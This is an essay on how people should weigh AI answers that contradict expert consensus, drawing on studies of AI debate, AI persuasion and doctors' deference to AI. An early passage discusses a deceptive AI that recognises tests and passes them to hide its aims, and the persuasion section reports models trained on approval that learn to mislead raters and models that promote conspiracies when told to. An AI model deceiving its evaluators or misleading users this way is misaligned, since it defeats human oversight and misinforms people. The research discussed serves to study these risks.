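The philosopher John Danaher compared this argument in 2015 with a religious one. Some believers say that seemingly pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons that people can't understand. Danaher worries that this kind of reasoning is hard to limit. If an AI's good behaviour can always be part of a plan we can't detect, no test could reassure us that it is safe, and we would lose the ordinary way of finding out.

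A test provides some evidence of whether an AI is trustworthy unless trustworthy and deceptive AIs are equally likely to pass it. Suppose a trustworthy AI passes 99% of the time and a deceptive one 90%. Passing once multiplies the odds that the AI is trustworthy by 1.1. If the AI passes ten tests and the results are independent for each kind of AI, the odds are multiplied by about 2.6, which would raise a 50% chance to 72%. If the deceptive AI recognises every test and always passes, passing provides no reassurance, however many tests are run.

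Testers can therefore learn more by making tests harder to recognise than by running more of them. Greenblatt suggests misleading the AI about which situations are tests, if necessary by building an entire fake world, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In his other proposals, he assumes that researchers have already dealt with deliberate deception by other means.

Danaher's worry matters much less for honest mistakes. An AI that has misunderstood the evidence about rent control can't deliberately hide a mistake it hasn't detected. Tests on similar questions can catch that kind of error, even if they can't rule out deception.

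## Whether people can judge an AI's arguments

A person who doubts an AI's answer can ask for its reasons. If she can judge them well, she doesn't need to defer to anyone. This is realistic in some fields, because checking an argument can be much easier than finding it. The Jacobian conjecture stood for 87 years, but anyone who knows enough algebra can check the counterexample. Looking up a cited figure or repeating a calculation is easier still.

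An AI's argument is harder to check when it rests on a large literature. Suppose an AI cites 40 studies to argue that rent control makes housing cheaper in the long run. A careful reader could confirm in a few days that every study exists and that the AI reports its findings correctly. But to learn whether the 40 are a fair selection, she would have to look for the studies the AI left out and judge how good they are, which is most of the work of reviewing the literature herself.

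Philosophical arguments can be short and still hard to judge. An AI might argue that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit, that farming animals for meat does this, and that eating meat is therefore wrong. The conclusion clearly follows, so the dispute is about the premises. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can reject a premise, but she can't easily tell whether she is rejecting it because it is false or because she wants to keep eating meat.

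Small doubts also compound over a long argument. If a reader is 99% sure of each of 50 steps, and the chances of error are independent, the chance that all 50 are sound is only about 61%.

### Debate between two AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to make hard arguments easier to judge. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. In the rent control example, the second AI could name the best studies that the first left out. The judge would then have to assess a few disputed points instead of the whole literature.

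The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A debater with a false answer has to keep its story consistent while an equally capable opponent looks for the weakest part. The assumption is plausible when the judge can check the weak part once somebody points it out, but less so when a refutation is much longer or more technical than the lie. A debater could also use so many steps that its opponent can't find the faulty one, even though the opponent knows the argument is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument and have proposed more elaborate forms of debate to deal with it.

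*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical views. Experts had checked the 121 claims against journal articles. In 448 sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was right about half the time. The table shows how often judges were right before and after each session.

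| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing the single adviser. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but the gap was larger for mainstream judges because the single adviser made them less accurate.

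The sceptics were also almost as accurate as everyone else at the start, so their general views mostly hadn't misled them about these claims. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems about people whose beliefs conflict with the facts.

Debate had a similar effect on confidence. Mainstream judges' confidence moved 15.3 points towards the correct answer after a debate, but 12.6 points away from it after the single adviser. Sceptics' confidence moved towards the correct answer in both cases, by 14.6 points after a debate and 6.9 after the single adviser. Even so, the judges' Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after a debate, only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. It was 0.335 after the single adviser.

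The sessions with one adviser are closer to an ordinary user's experience when her AI contradicts her. Judges switched answers 75% of the time when the adviser correctly opposed them, and 51% of the time when it wrongly opposed a correct answer. So if an AI changes someone's mind, the odds that it is right should rise by a factor of only about 1.5. For mainstream judges, the factor was 1.3.

An adviser that is right half the time is a good test of whether people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, but most real advisers are right more often. If this one had been right 90% of the time, and the judges had responded to its right and wrong arguments as they did in the experiment, the judges would have been right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. If they had deferred to it, they would have been right 90% of the time. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how reliable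 the AI is, as on most contested questions.

Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the people. When they gave it a particular participant's background and COVID-19 beliefs and told it to answer as that person, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew about this persona and 77.3% if they didn't. It isn't obvious why imitating a less accurate person should make a model more accurate, and a later experiment didn't find the same benefit.

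### Debates on unfamiliar subjects

For that later experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well and wrote 100 pairs of statements about them, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded early research and then gave up. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short rounds, and each person saw only one debate.

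Among the 92 people who judged the same statements before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who heard a single adviser instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. After a debate, 21% of judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched from right to wrong. After hearing the adviser, 20% switched to the right answer and 23% to a wrong one. The adviser still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

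Debate clearly corrected more mistakes than it caused, but the 16-point gain is less impressive because the debate group started ten points below the adviser group and finished only nine points above it. With 92 judges, 57.6% accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. In another 89 sessions, the researchers asked about a related pair of statements after the debate to see whether judges had learned something general. They were right 58.4% of the time, which could also be chance.

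Combining judges' votes worked better. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing a debate in a chat room did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance, and Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma is a small open-weight model. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and the larger models already knew many of the answers. Earlier experiments fit this explanation: debate worked best when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't seen. If this explanation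 is right, debate may help less with moral questions on which both sides already accept the same facts.

The researchers also had AI judges discuss the debates in panels of seven, after telling some judges to hold true beliefs and others to hold false ones. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong answer 9% of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong answer 28% of the time. Carro and colleagues point out that the first result could challenge the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but judges who kept a false belief may have been following their instructions.

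Both experiments needed questions whose answers the researchers considered known, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a judge who changed her mind had become more accurate. Carro and colleagues say they avoided politically polarised subjects partly for this reason. They took their true statements from sources such as NASA, without having specialists check them, and Rahman and colleagues relied on journal articles. Because both experiments treated the answer in established sources as correct, they show that debate can move people towards what experts already accept, but not that it would help a correct AI persuade people that a consensus is mistaken.

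Debate could easily lead a judge to the wrong answer. In September 2026, an AI defending the exponential time hypothesis could have pointed to decades of failed attempts to find a faster method, while its opponent would have had little beyond Ryan Williams's doubts. A sensible judge would probably have chosen the wrong side. Researchers could study this by training models only on old text and having them debate claims that were accepted at the time.

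### Persuasive arguments that are less accurate

An AI has less reason to keep its arguments accurate when it has no opponent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The most effective of eight strategies was to present many facts and a lot of evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

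The extra facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o used this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with an average of about one across all conditions.

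The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of saying more rather than what changed people's minds. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People were responding to the amount of apparent evidence, and few could check 22 claims while chatting. Since the issues were matters of political opinion, the experiment can't show whether people's final views were better or worse.

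Training can make an AI's answers more convincing without making them much more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long stories, using a reward based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer. The share of answers they approved rose by 9.4 percentage points after the training, but the model's accuracy hardly improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 47% of its answers before and 70% after.

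Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in this experiment. The software cut the stories so short that, for more than 85% of the questions, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The automatic grader that supplied the reward didn't see the stories. When they fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the study with human raters, and they agree that training on people's approval can give a model an incentive to mislead them.

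The original result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. But its flawed setup resembles a contested question, where neither the model nor the grader can establish the answer and the reward goes to whatever sounds convincing. Even under those conditions, the outcome isn't inevitable. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened text but kept the newer model, the model's accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't get worse.

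Other experiments had results similar to Wen's. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test about shopping advice, it also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to mislead). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for changing beliefs fabricated more. However, combining better starting models, guidance on strategy and rewards for honest methods made models both better behaved and more persuasive.

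### Conversations that correct false beliefs

The same persuasive ability can help people who are mistaken. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Within days of each event, some participants discussed their theory with an AI that tried to talk them out of it. On a 100-point scale, their belief fell about seven points more than that of people who chatted with an AI about something else, and about six points more than that of people who read a list of the known facts.

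Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI had little evidence to offer. It urged caution and asked people what would change their minds more often than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories. Evidence of lasting effects was mixed. Two months later, people who had discussed the Trump theories were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk conversations, there was no clear effect on beliefs about a new shooting, though general belief in conspiracies was slightly lower.

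An AI can also talk people into believing a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then told an AI to argue for or against it. By the researchers' check, about nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results.

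So when an AI changed someone's mind, that was almost no evidence that it was right. A very large change was slightly better evidence, because 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

GPT-4o, when told to use only accurate arguments, still lowered belief by 11.0 points in arguing against a theory but raised it by only 4.6 points in arguing for one, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points even when the model was told to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points.

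Checking each of an AI's claims would not have been enough to protect people. Belief in a theory still rose in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims in favour of it were most accurate, by 10.7 points with the unguarded model and by 5.1 points with the model limited to accurate arguments. An AI can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. For example, it could cite 40 real studies on rent control and ignore 60 others.

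The effects were reversible. When a second conversation corrected the unguarded model's false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. That is reassuring when somebody knows which claims are false, but on a contested question people would have to judge the correction as well.

### Refusing to be moved by arguments

One response is to stop letting such arguments change one's mind. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, first published in 2013), the blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy for subjects where a person can't tell good arguments from bad ones. The essay's main example is the work of Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world. Alexander found Velikovsky's book completely convincing, then the rebuttals equally convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals.

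This ended when Alexander read other unorthodox historians. Their theories also seemed almost proven, but they contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that his finding an argument about ancient history convincing was no evidence that it was true, and he went back to believing the professors. A chatbot user can run a similar test by asking for the best case for each side in separate conversations. If both convince her, her own reaction is a poor guide on that subject.

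The reasoning is sound if false arguments seem as convincing as true ones. Suppose a user gives an AI a 10% chance of being right against the experts, and its argument then convinces her. If she responds to arguments as Rahman's judges did, finding 75% of the true ones and 51% of the false ones convincing, the chance that the AI is right rises only to 14%. If the argument is instead a short calculation, and she would accept 99% of correct calculations and 1% of incorrect ones, the chance rises to 92%. She should therefore be stubborn about some subjects and not others. Alexander limits the policy to fields that he knows little about and that are full of deceptive arguments.

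The policy blocks true corrections as well as false ones. If an AI found that historians had misdated a whole civilisation, someone who follows the policy would ignore even a perfect argument for it. Alexander accepts this drawback. He writes that people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it.

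Disregarding an AI's arguments does less harm if specialists keep examining them. Alexander defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them. This delays a true correction but doesn't stop it. A layperson can likewise wait to see whether an AI's argument changes the minds of people who can assess it. Waiting doesn't help if specialists also refuse to examine the argument, or if nobody can judge it, as may be true of some moral questions.

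Someone who ignores an AI's arguments can still accept its answer. Alexander believes the professors because they seem more reliable than the cranks, not because their arguments are more convincing. If an AI had a good record of being right when it disagreed with historians, the same reasoning would favour believing the AI, even for someone who found its arguments weak.

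## Deciding how to act while the disagreement lasts

People often have to act before anyone knows whether the AI is right. Their decision should depend on both how likely it is to be right and how much harm each mistake would do, since wrongly following it can be much more or less harmful than wrongly ignoring it.

### How sure to be before acting

Suppose an AI that contradicts a consensus is right with probability *p*. Let *F* be the cost of acting on its answer if it is wrong, and *M* the cost of ignoring it if it is right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and ignoring it has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which means that:

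*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If wrongly acting on the AI's answer would be nine times as harmful as wrongly ignoring it, acting is justified only when the probability that the AI is right exceeds 0.9. That threshold falls to 0.1 if wrongly ignoring the answer would be nine times as harmful as wrongly acting on it.

In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old patient whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and recommends outpatient follow-up, while an AI advises immediate admission for heart tests. If sending home a patient with a heart condition would be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the threshold for admission is a 5% chance of a heart condition. The doctor could be 90% sure that the AI is wrong and still be right to admit the patient, because the remaining 10% is above that threshold.

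The rule can go wrong when *M* is enormous. If an AI predicts a catastrophe unless people follow its advice, the threshold falls almost to zero, so even a tiny chance that the AI is right seems enough to justify following it. But following strange advice might also cause a catastrophe, which would raise *F*. People shouldn't accept an AI's own estimate of the stakes if they have no other reason to believe it.

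Suppose an AI contradicts a guideline by advising a patient to stop taking a medicine. If she needs the medicine, stopping will cause 90 days of illness. If she doesn't need it, continuing will cause ten days of side effects. Counting all these days as equally bad, she should stop only if the AI is more than 90% likely to be right. She gives it a 60% chance, so she should continue, with an expected 0.6 × 10 = 6 bad days rather than the 0.4 × 90 = 36 expected from stopping. A cheap test or a reversible trial can be better than either acting on the AI's advice or ignoring it.

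Suppose she would lose one day by taking a blood test that is right 95% of the time, whether or not she needs the medicine. If the result supports the AI, the AI's chance of being right rises to about 97%, and she should stop the medicine. If the result contradicts the AI, that chance falls to about 7%, and she should continue. Her expected loss, including the day for the test, is 3.1 days, about half what it was without the test. But if the test were right only 80% of the time, a result supporting the AI would raise its chance of being right to only 86%. She would continue whatever the result, so the test would be useless even if she lost nothing by taking it.

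She could instead stop for a month while her doctor watches for problems. If she does need the medicine, she loses five days before the doctor restarts it. Trying this makes sense if the chance that she doesn't need it is above 5/(5 + 10), or one in three, so 60% is easily enough, and her expected loss is two days. This works only if any harm appears within the month and ends when she restarts. A city couldn't undo a two-year trial of rent control so easily, because builders might already have cancelled projects. Two years may also be too short to show the long-run effect on rents.

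### How people respond to contrary advice

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible because people in the first experiments had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

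Doctors have made similar mistakes. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4. It didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians who used only conventional resources. Better prompts may explain part of that gap, because the researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view, but physicians with AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

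In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. Physicians adopted the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where only the AI was right, and gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where only they were right.

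The physicians therefore ended up right in 141 of these 219 disagreements. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 171 of them, and in 87.5% of all 736 decisions. This doesn't justify always following it with patients, because the questions came from public tests that the model may have seen in training. With the same family of model, the system was right only 62% of the time on newer case reports, where it had to answer in its own words.

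The AI's citations made physicians more willing to switch to its answer, whether or not it was right. When they thought at least one source supported the AI, they adopted 77% of its correct answers but gave up 65% of their correct answers when it was wrong. When they thought no source supported it, the figures were 34% and 8%. Apparent support was only a weak sign that the AI was right. It was present in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 48% of those where the physician was right. The last figure comes from only 48 cases.

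Training doesn't fully protect doctors from bad AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessing tissue samples changed their answer to match contrary AI advice in 67 of 560 assessments. They were right to switch 29 times and wrong 38 times.

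*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which much less harm occurred. The AI led pathologists into an error in only 12 of 5,264 observations. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so it misled a pathologist in about one in ten of the cases where it was wrong.

Warnings about an AI's reliability can help people use its advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its recommendations for three of them contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general test accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other models rated each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The light may work less well outside the experiment,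 because other models can probably detect an inserted error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves.

### Procedures for disagreements in medicine

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician may go ahead if an AI confirms their diagnosis but must get a second physician's opinion if the AI contradicts it. Their argument is mainly about responsibility. Two physicians can exchange reasons and answer for the result, while an AI can't take responsibility for a mistake. They compare an AI that disagrees to a trusted colleague who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think the first physician shouldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record was.

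Most physicians surveyed in *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* said they would ask for a third opinion if they disagreed with an AI. The share was 53% if the AI was as accurate as physicians and 68% if it was more accurate. In the second case, only 11% said they would follow the AI.

But a second physician doesn't always make the final answer more accurate. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, two physicians are each right 80% of the time, and all three make errors independently. If both physicians reject the AI's answer, it still has a 54% chance of being right, so a hospital that lets the second physician decide would choose the less likely answer. The AI's chance of being right would be even higher if the physicians tended to make some of the same mistakes.

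The second opinion also takes time. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Waiting for another doctor could be dangerous, and that doctor might recommend a third option. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the AI's speed. They would drop the rule where no doctors are available, because some medical care is better than none.

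Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justification too, because the physician and the AI can agree and both be wrong. *AI and XAI second opinion* calls this "false confirmation", and the rule of disagreement would never catch it. Jongsma and Sand point out that requiring another physician in every case would cancel out the time saved by using AI, and they treat this as a possible reason to reject the rule. A hospital could instead have a second physician check a random sample of the cases where the AI and the first physician agree. That would show how common false confirmation is, using a fraction of the physician time needed to check every case.

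Doctors can also consult the AI first and work backwards to a diagnosis that matches the AI's. Kempt and Nagel discuss this risk in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) and suggest a system that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis.

Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure, including always deferring to the AI or always overruling it. They suggest that the doctor in their example might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners. This could be sensible if the AI's answer has changed the doctor's view of the risks, but a compromise isn't automatically safer, because a short course could cause bleeding and still fail to treat the clot.

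Their example also gives a good reason to tell the patient about the disagreement. The AI and the doctor are both cautious, but about different dangers. Even if they agreed on how likely each danger is, they could disagree about which is worse, and that depends largely on what the patient fears more. So the AI and the doctor can estimate *p*, but the patient should have a say in *F* and *M*.

Telling patients about the disagreement takes time and may alarm them, and many would leave the decision to the doctor anyway. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, 67% of patients said the physician's diagnosis should prevail in a disagreement, and 3% said the AI's should. Only one focus group participant in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026) would trust an AI's diagnosis and go ahead with treatment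 if their own doctor doubted it. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 30.5% of the students agreed that the patient should choose between the doctor's judgment and the AI's. These studies show what people prefer, but not whether telling patients leads to better decisions.

Hospitals could also record each time a doctor overrides an AI, along with the reason and what later happened to the patient. The European Union's AI Act already requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can override them, but Pozzi and colleagues note that such rules don't specify when they should. A record would help by showing how often the AI was right when doctors overrode it. Keeping it would take some staff time, and doctors who feared that a lawyer might use it against them could start following the AI against their own judgement. If hospitals also recorded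 the cases where doctors followed the AI despite disagreeing with it, overriding would look less like the only risky choice.

Telling people that advice comes from an AI may also affect how well they review it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed mammograms that another radiologist or an AI had already read. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether that reader was a radiologist or an AI, and 13.6% when they didn't. They were about twice as likely to correct a mistaken AI reading as an equally mistaken human one, but they also dismissed 13 correct AI findings.

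### When many people defer to the same models

Widespread deference can reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining ones worse. Suppose 1,000 doctors each get 10% of questions wrong, with independent errors. On a typical question, about 100 of them are wrong. If they all adopt the answers of an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, they make half as many mistakes, but all 1,000 are wrong on the same five questions out of 100. When every doctor makes the same mistake, no patients receive the alternative treatment, so nobody can compare the results. Some harms also grow faster than the number of people who make the mistake. A farmer who plants the wrong crop loses a year's income, but if every farmer plants it, there may be a famine.

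Deference also makes later agreement harder to interpret. Suppose an AI contradicts a consensus and 60 of 100 experts adopt its answer without checking. The other 40 examine the question and split evenly. A survey would then show 80% of experts agreeing with the AI, although only half of those who checked did. Later models may then be trained on what all these experts write. Asking experts to record their own answer before they see the AI's would preserve some independent evidence.

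Some evidence supports Lange's worry that specialists who defer to an AI will lose the skill to notice its mistakes. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had started using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found such a growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres started using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

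In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam, taken without the chatbot, than students who never had access to it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. Kempt and Nagel argue that their rule would protect doctors' skills because doctors would still make the first diagnosis. That is plausible, but the Polish study doesn't test it, because the AI there highlighted growths while doctors were still looking for them.

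Some evidence suggests that AI narrows what people write and think. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI writing assistant favoured one side tended to argue for that side, and their own opinions moved towards it. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that readers rated short stories more highly when the writers had used AI-generated ideas, but those stories were more alike. Neither experiment measured deference to AI on a factual question, where a narrower range of opinion can be an improvement if people converge on the correct answer.

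Refusing to defer also leads to mistakes, which are easy to overlook because nobody counts the correct answers that people ignore. Chanda's physicians passed up 61 correct answers in 171 chances. In a British study of about 116,000 breast scans, the AI flagged 25% of the cancers that appeared between one screening and the next, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. If a profession's guidelines require everyone to ignore AI, the whole profession can repeat the same mistake, just as it can when deference is widespread.

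A profession can get most of the benefit of AI and still keep a check on it if a small share of its members continue to work without it. For example, radiologists could read one in 20 mammograms before seeing the AI's answer. This would take extra time, but it would help them maintain their skills and show whether the AI's accuracy was slipping.

### Three policies on the same mammograms

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to compare keeping to the experts' view, following the AI, and investigating when the AI disagrees. The researchers used old mammograms from 45,602 British women, 723 of whom had cancer found at that screening or in the next 39 months. Normally, two people read each mammogram, and *arbitrators* settle any disagreement about whether to recall the woman for more tests. One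 of the study's two centres also sends recalls to arbitration when both readers agree. The researchers replaced the second reader with an AI and had pairs of readers redo the arbitration.

| Policy | Women with cancer recalled (of 723) | Women without cancer recalled (of 44,879) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the experts: two human readers, then arbitration | 347 | about 1,570 |
| Follow the AI's warnings: recall every woman whom the AI or the first reader flags | 473 | about 5,300 |
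| Investigate: one human reader and the AI, then human arbitration | 356 | about 1,440 |

Following the AI's warnings instead of the experts would recall 126 more women with cancer and about 3,700 more without it, so about 3.3% of the extra recalls would be justified. By the threshold rule, this is worthwhile if missing a chance to find a cancer is more than about 30 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people would accept that trade, but the true benefit is smaller. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known. Recalling the women in those 36 cases might not have led doctors to the cancer.

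Investigating recalled only nine more women with cancer than keeping to the experts, a difference that could be due to chance. But it cut the estimated reading time by about 40%, even though arbitrations rose by 53%. The arbitrators rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, but they also rejected most of its early warnings. The AI and the first reader together had flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors found only later, and arbitration reduced that share to about 8%.

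The investigation probably achieved so little because the arbitrators examined the same kind of images in which other readers had seen nothing wrong. A different test can do better. ESMO's *AI-based score as a selection tool for supplemental MRI after negative mammography* describes a Swedish trial that offered MRI scans to some women whose mammograms looked normal to radiologists but had high AI scores. The trial found 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 16.5 in an earlier trial that chose women by breast density. The comparison is rough because the trials involved different women, but the scans found cancers that the radiologists had missed. Similarly, a city whose AI disagrees with economists about rent control would learn more from new data on rents than from having another panel of economists review the same studies.
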